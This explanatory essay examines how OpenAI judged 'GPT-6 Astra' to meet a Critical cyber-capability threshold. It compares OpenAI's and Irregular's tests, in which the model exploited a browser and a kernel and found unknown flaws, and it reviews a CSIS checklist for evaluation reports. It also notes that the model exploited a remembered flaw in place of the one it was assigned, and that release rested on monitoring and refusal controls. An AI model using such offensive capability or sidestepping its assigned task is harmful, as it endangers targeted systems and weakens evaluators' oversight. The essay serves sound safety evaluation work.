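More evidence helps most when the sources have different weaknesses. A cyber range without defenders, an uplift study and a record of real attacks can each fill gaps in the others. Ten ranges without defenders still don't test how a model performs against defenders, and consistent results across them could make a developer overconfident.

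It also matters who gathers the evidence. Goldstein and Sastry note that a company's own staff may know best how to get results from its models but may also feel pressure to play down risks or leave some untested. Outside contractors bring other expertise, but confidentiality agreements may discourage them from speaking publicly. A government institute or another third party could oversee the testing instead, but would need enough money, security and access to do it well.

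### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. The early results were too strong for OpenAI to argue that the model lacked this capability, though it had not yet found that the model had it. OpenAI tightened security around the model, paused internal work that didn't meet the new controls and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI said it now believed Astra met the threshold, and it released the model two days later.

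A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human intervention, find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them. The second is that it can carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI follows the first condition in explaining its decision, saying that Astra can do such work across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". OpenAI therefore already assumes that an attacker has some complementary assets.

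Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

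The most direct evidence came from tests on a widely used browser and an operating system's kernel, the core that controls the rest of the system. According to OpenAI, experts supervised for safety and checked the results but could not offer ideas. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, which are AI agents working under it. It broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the tested version lacked some of the security measures in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public release. On the kernel, it took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

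Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in Irregular's FrontierCyber tests and discovered previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Irregular's finding is consistent with OpenAI's, because the threshold refers to "hardened" systems, not "fully hardened" ones, and the two organisations tested different targets in different conditions. In one of Irregular's tests, Astra exploited a browser after Irregular had switched off its content sandbox. A real attacker would have needed another exploit to escape that sandbox. Astra did escape the sandbox in OpenAI's browser test. OpenAI also gave the model public internet access, which Irregular did not. The published results don't show whether Astra succeeded in OpenAI's tests because it had more resources or because the targets were easier.

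The lower-bound argument also favours OpenAI's conclusion. If Astra broke into a hardened browser once, its failure against other targets doesn't cancel that success. It is less clear whether the evidence covers "many" hardened critical systems, because OpenAI describes only two such targets in its expert-led tests, and Irregular's wider range of successes did not include fully hardened ones. The Frontier Model Forum notes little agreement on what counts as state-of-the-art security, so careful evaluators could disagree about which systems to count.

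OpenAI's decision therefore relied on judgement as well as test results. It was still reasonable, because a mistaken Critical designation would mainly cause delay and inconvenience, while a mistaken lower one could leave a very capable model with inadequate safeguards. The public evidence for the second condition was weaker in September. It became stronger in December with Zero Energy, the range without a planted route described in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), although that network had no security team.

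Once OpenAI had accepted that Astra was Critical, it could no longer argue that the model was incapable of cyber attacks. It instead justified the release with a control argument, based on refusals, monitoring and limits on who could use the most advanced cyber capabilities.

### What to look for in an evaluation report

CSIS lists six things that an evaluation of dangerous capabilities should measure, and readers can also use the list as a checklist. The table applies it to the cyber sections of OpenAI's system card for Astra, one of the more detailed public reports.

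| What CSIS wants evaluators to measure | What OpenAI reports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The harmful outcome and threshold | The Critical threshold and three scenarios: a self-spreading exploit, disruption of critical infrastructure and a major financial intrusion | How the test results bear on each scenario |
| The actor and the resources it already has | "Well-resourced actors and smaller operations" | Their skills, staff, money and infrastructure |
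| The bottleneck that the model removes or weakens | Strong results at finding and exploiting unknown flaws | Which attackers this had been holding back |
| The change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise | Hours taken, success rates, and comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol | How the same attackers would do without the model |
| The human interventions and physical constraints that remain | Experts gave no ideas in the browser and kernel tests | What an attacker would still have to do to use the exploits against a real organisation |
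| Whether the capability also helps defenders | Reports of flaws to software makers, and a programme giving defenders access | Whether defenders gain more than attackers |

The most serious omission is Astra's effect on specific kinds of attackers. OpenAI says it considered whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost and effort an attack requires, but it doesn't publish the answer for any particular group. Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the models improved, but it can't show how much Astra would help a criminal group that already had specialists, or a novice with a few hundred dollars.

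OpenAI's biology sections do better on this point. They refer to a novice working with a known threat and name the suspected bottleneck, practical laboratory skill, which the tests then examine. But they don't state the novice's budget, time or access to a laboratory.

Some omissions may be deliberate. OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report on its safeguards because some of the details could help attackers, and it has shown its biological scenarios only to selected outsiders. Withholding exploits and methods of attack is sensible. But an attacker would learn very little from an assumed budget, team size or time limit. CSIS also asks developers to disclose enough about their methods and limitations for others to audit them.

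Readers also need to know which resources the evaluators supplied and which they withheld. OpenAI warns in general terms that longer runs, further training or a different scaffold might reveal more than its tests did. The description of the browser and kernel tests is more useful because it lists what the model had, so readers can see that the result may not apply to an attacker who lacks the target's source code. The card describes no test against a live security team, so readers can't tell how often the model would get caught.
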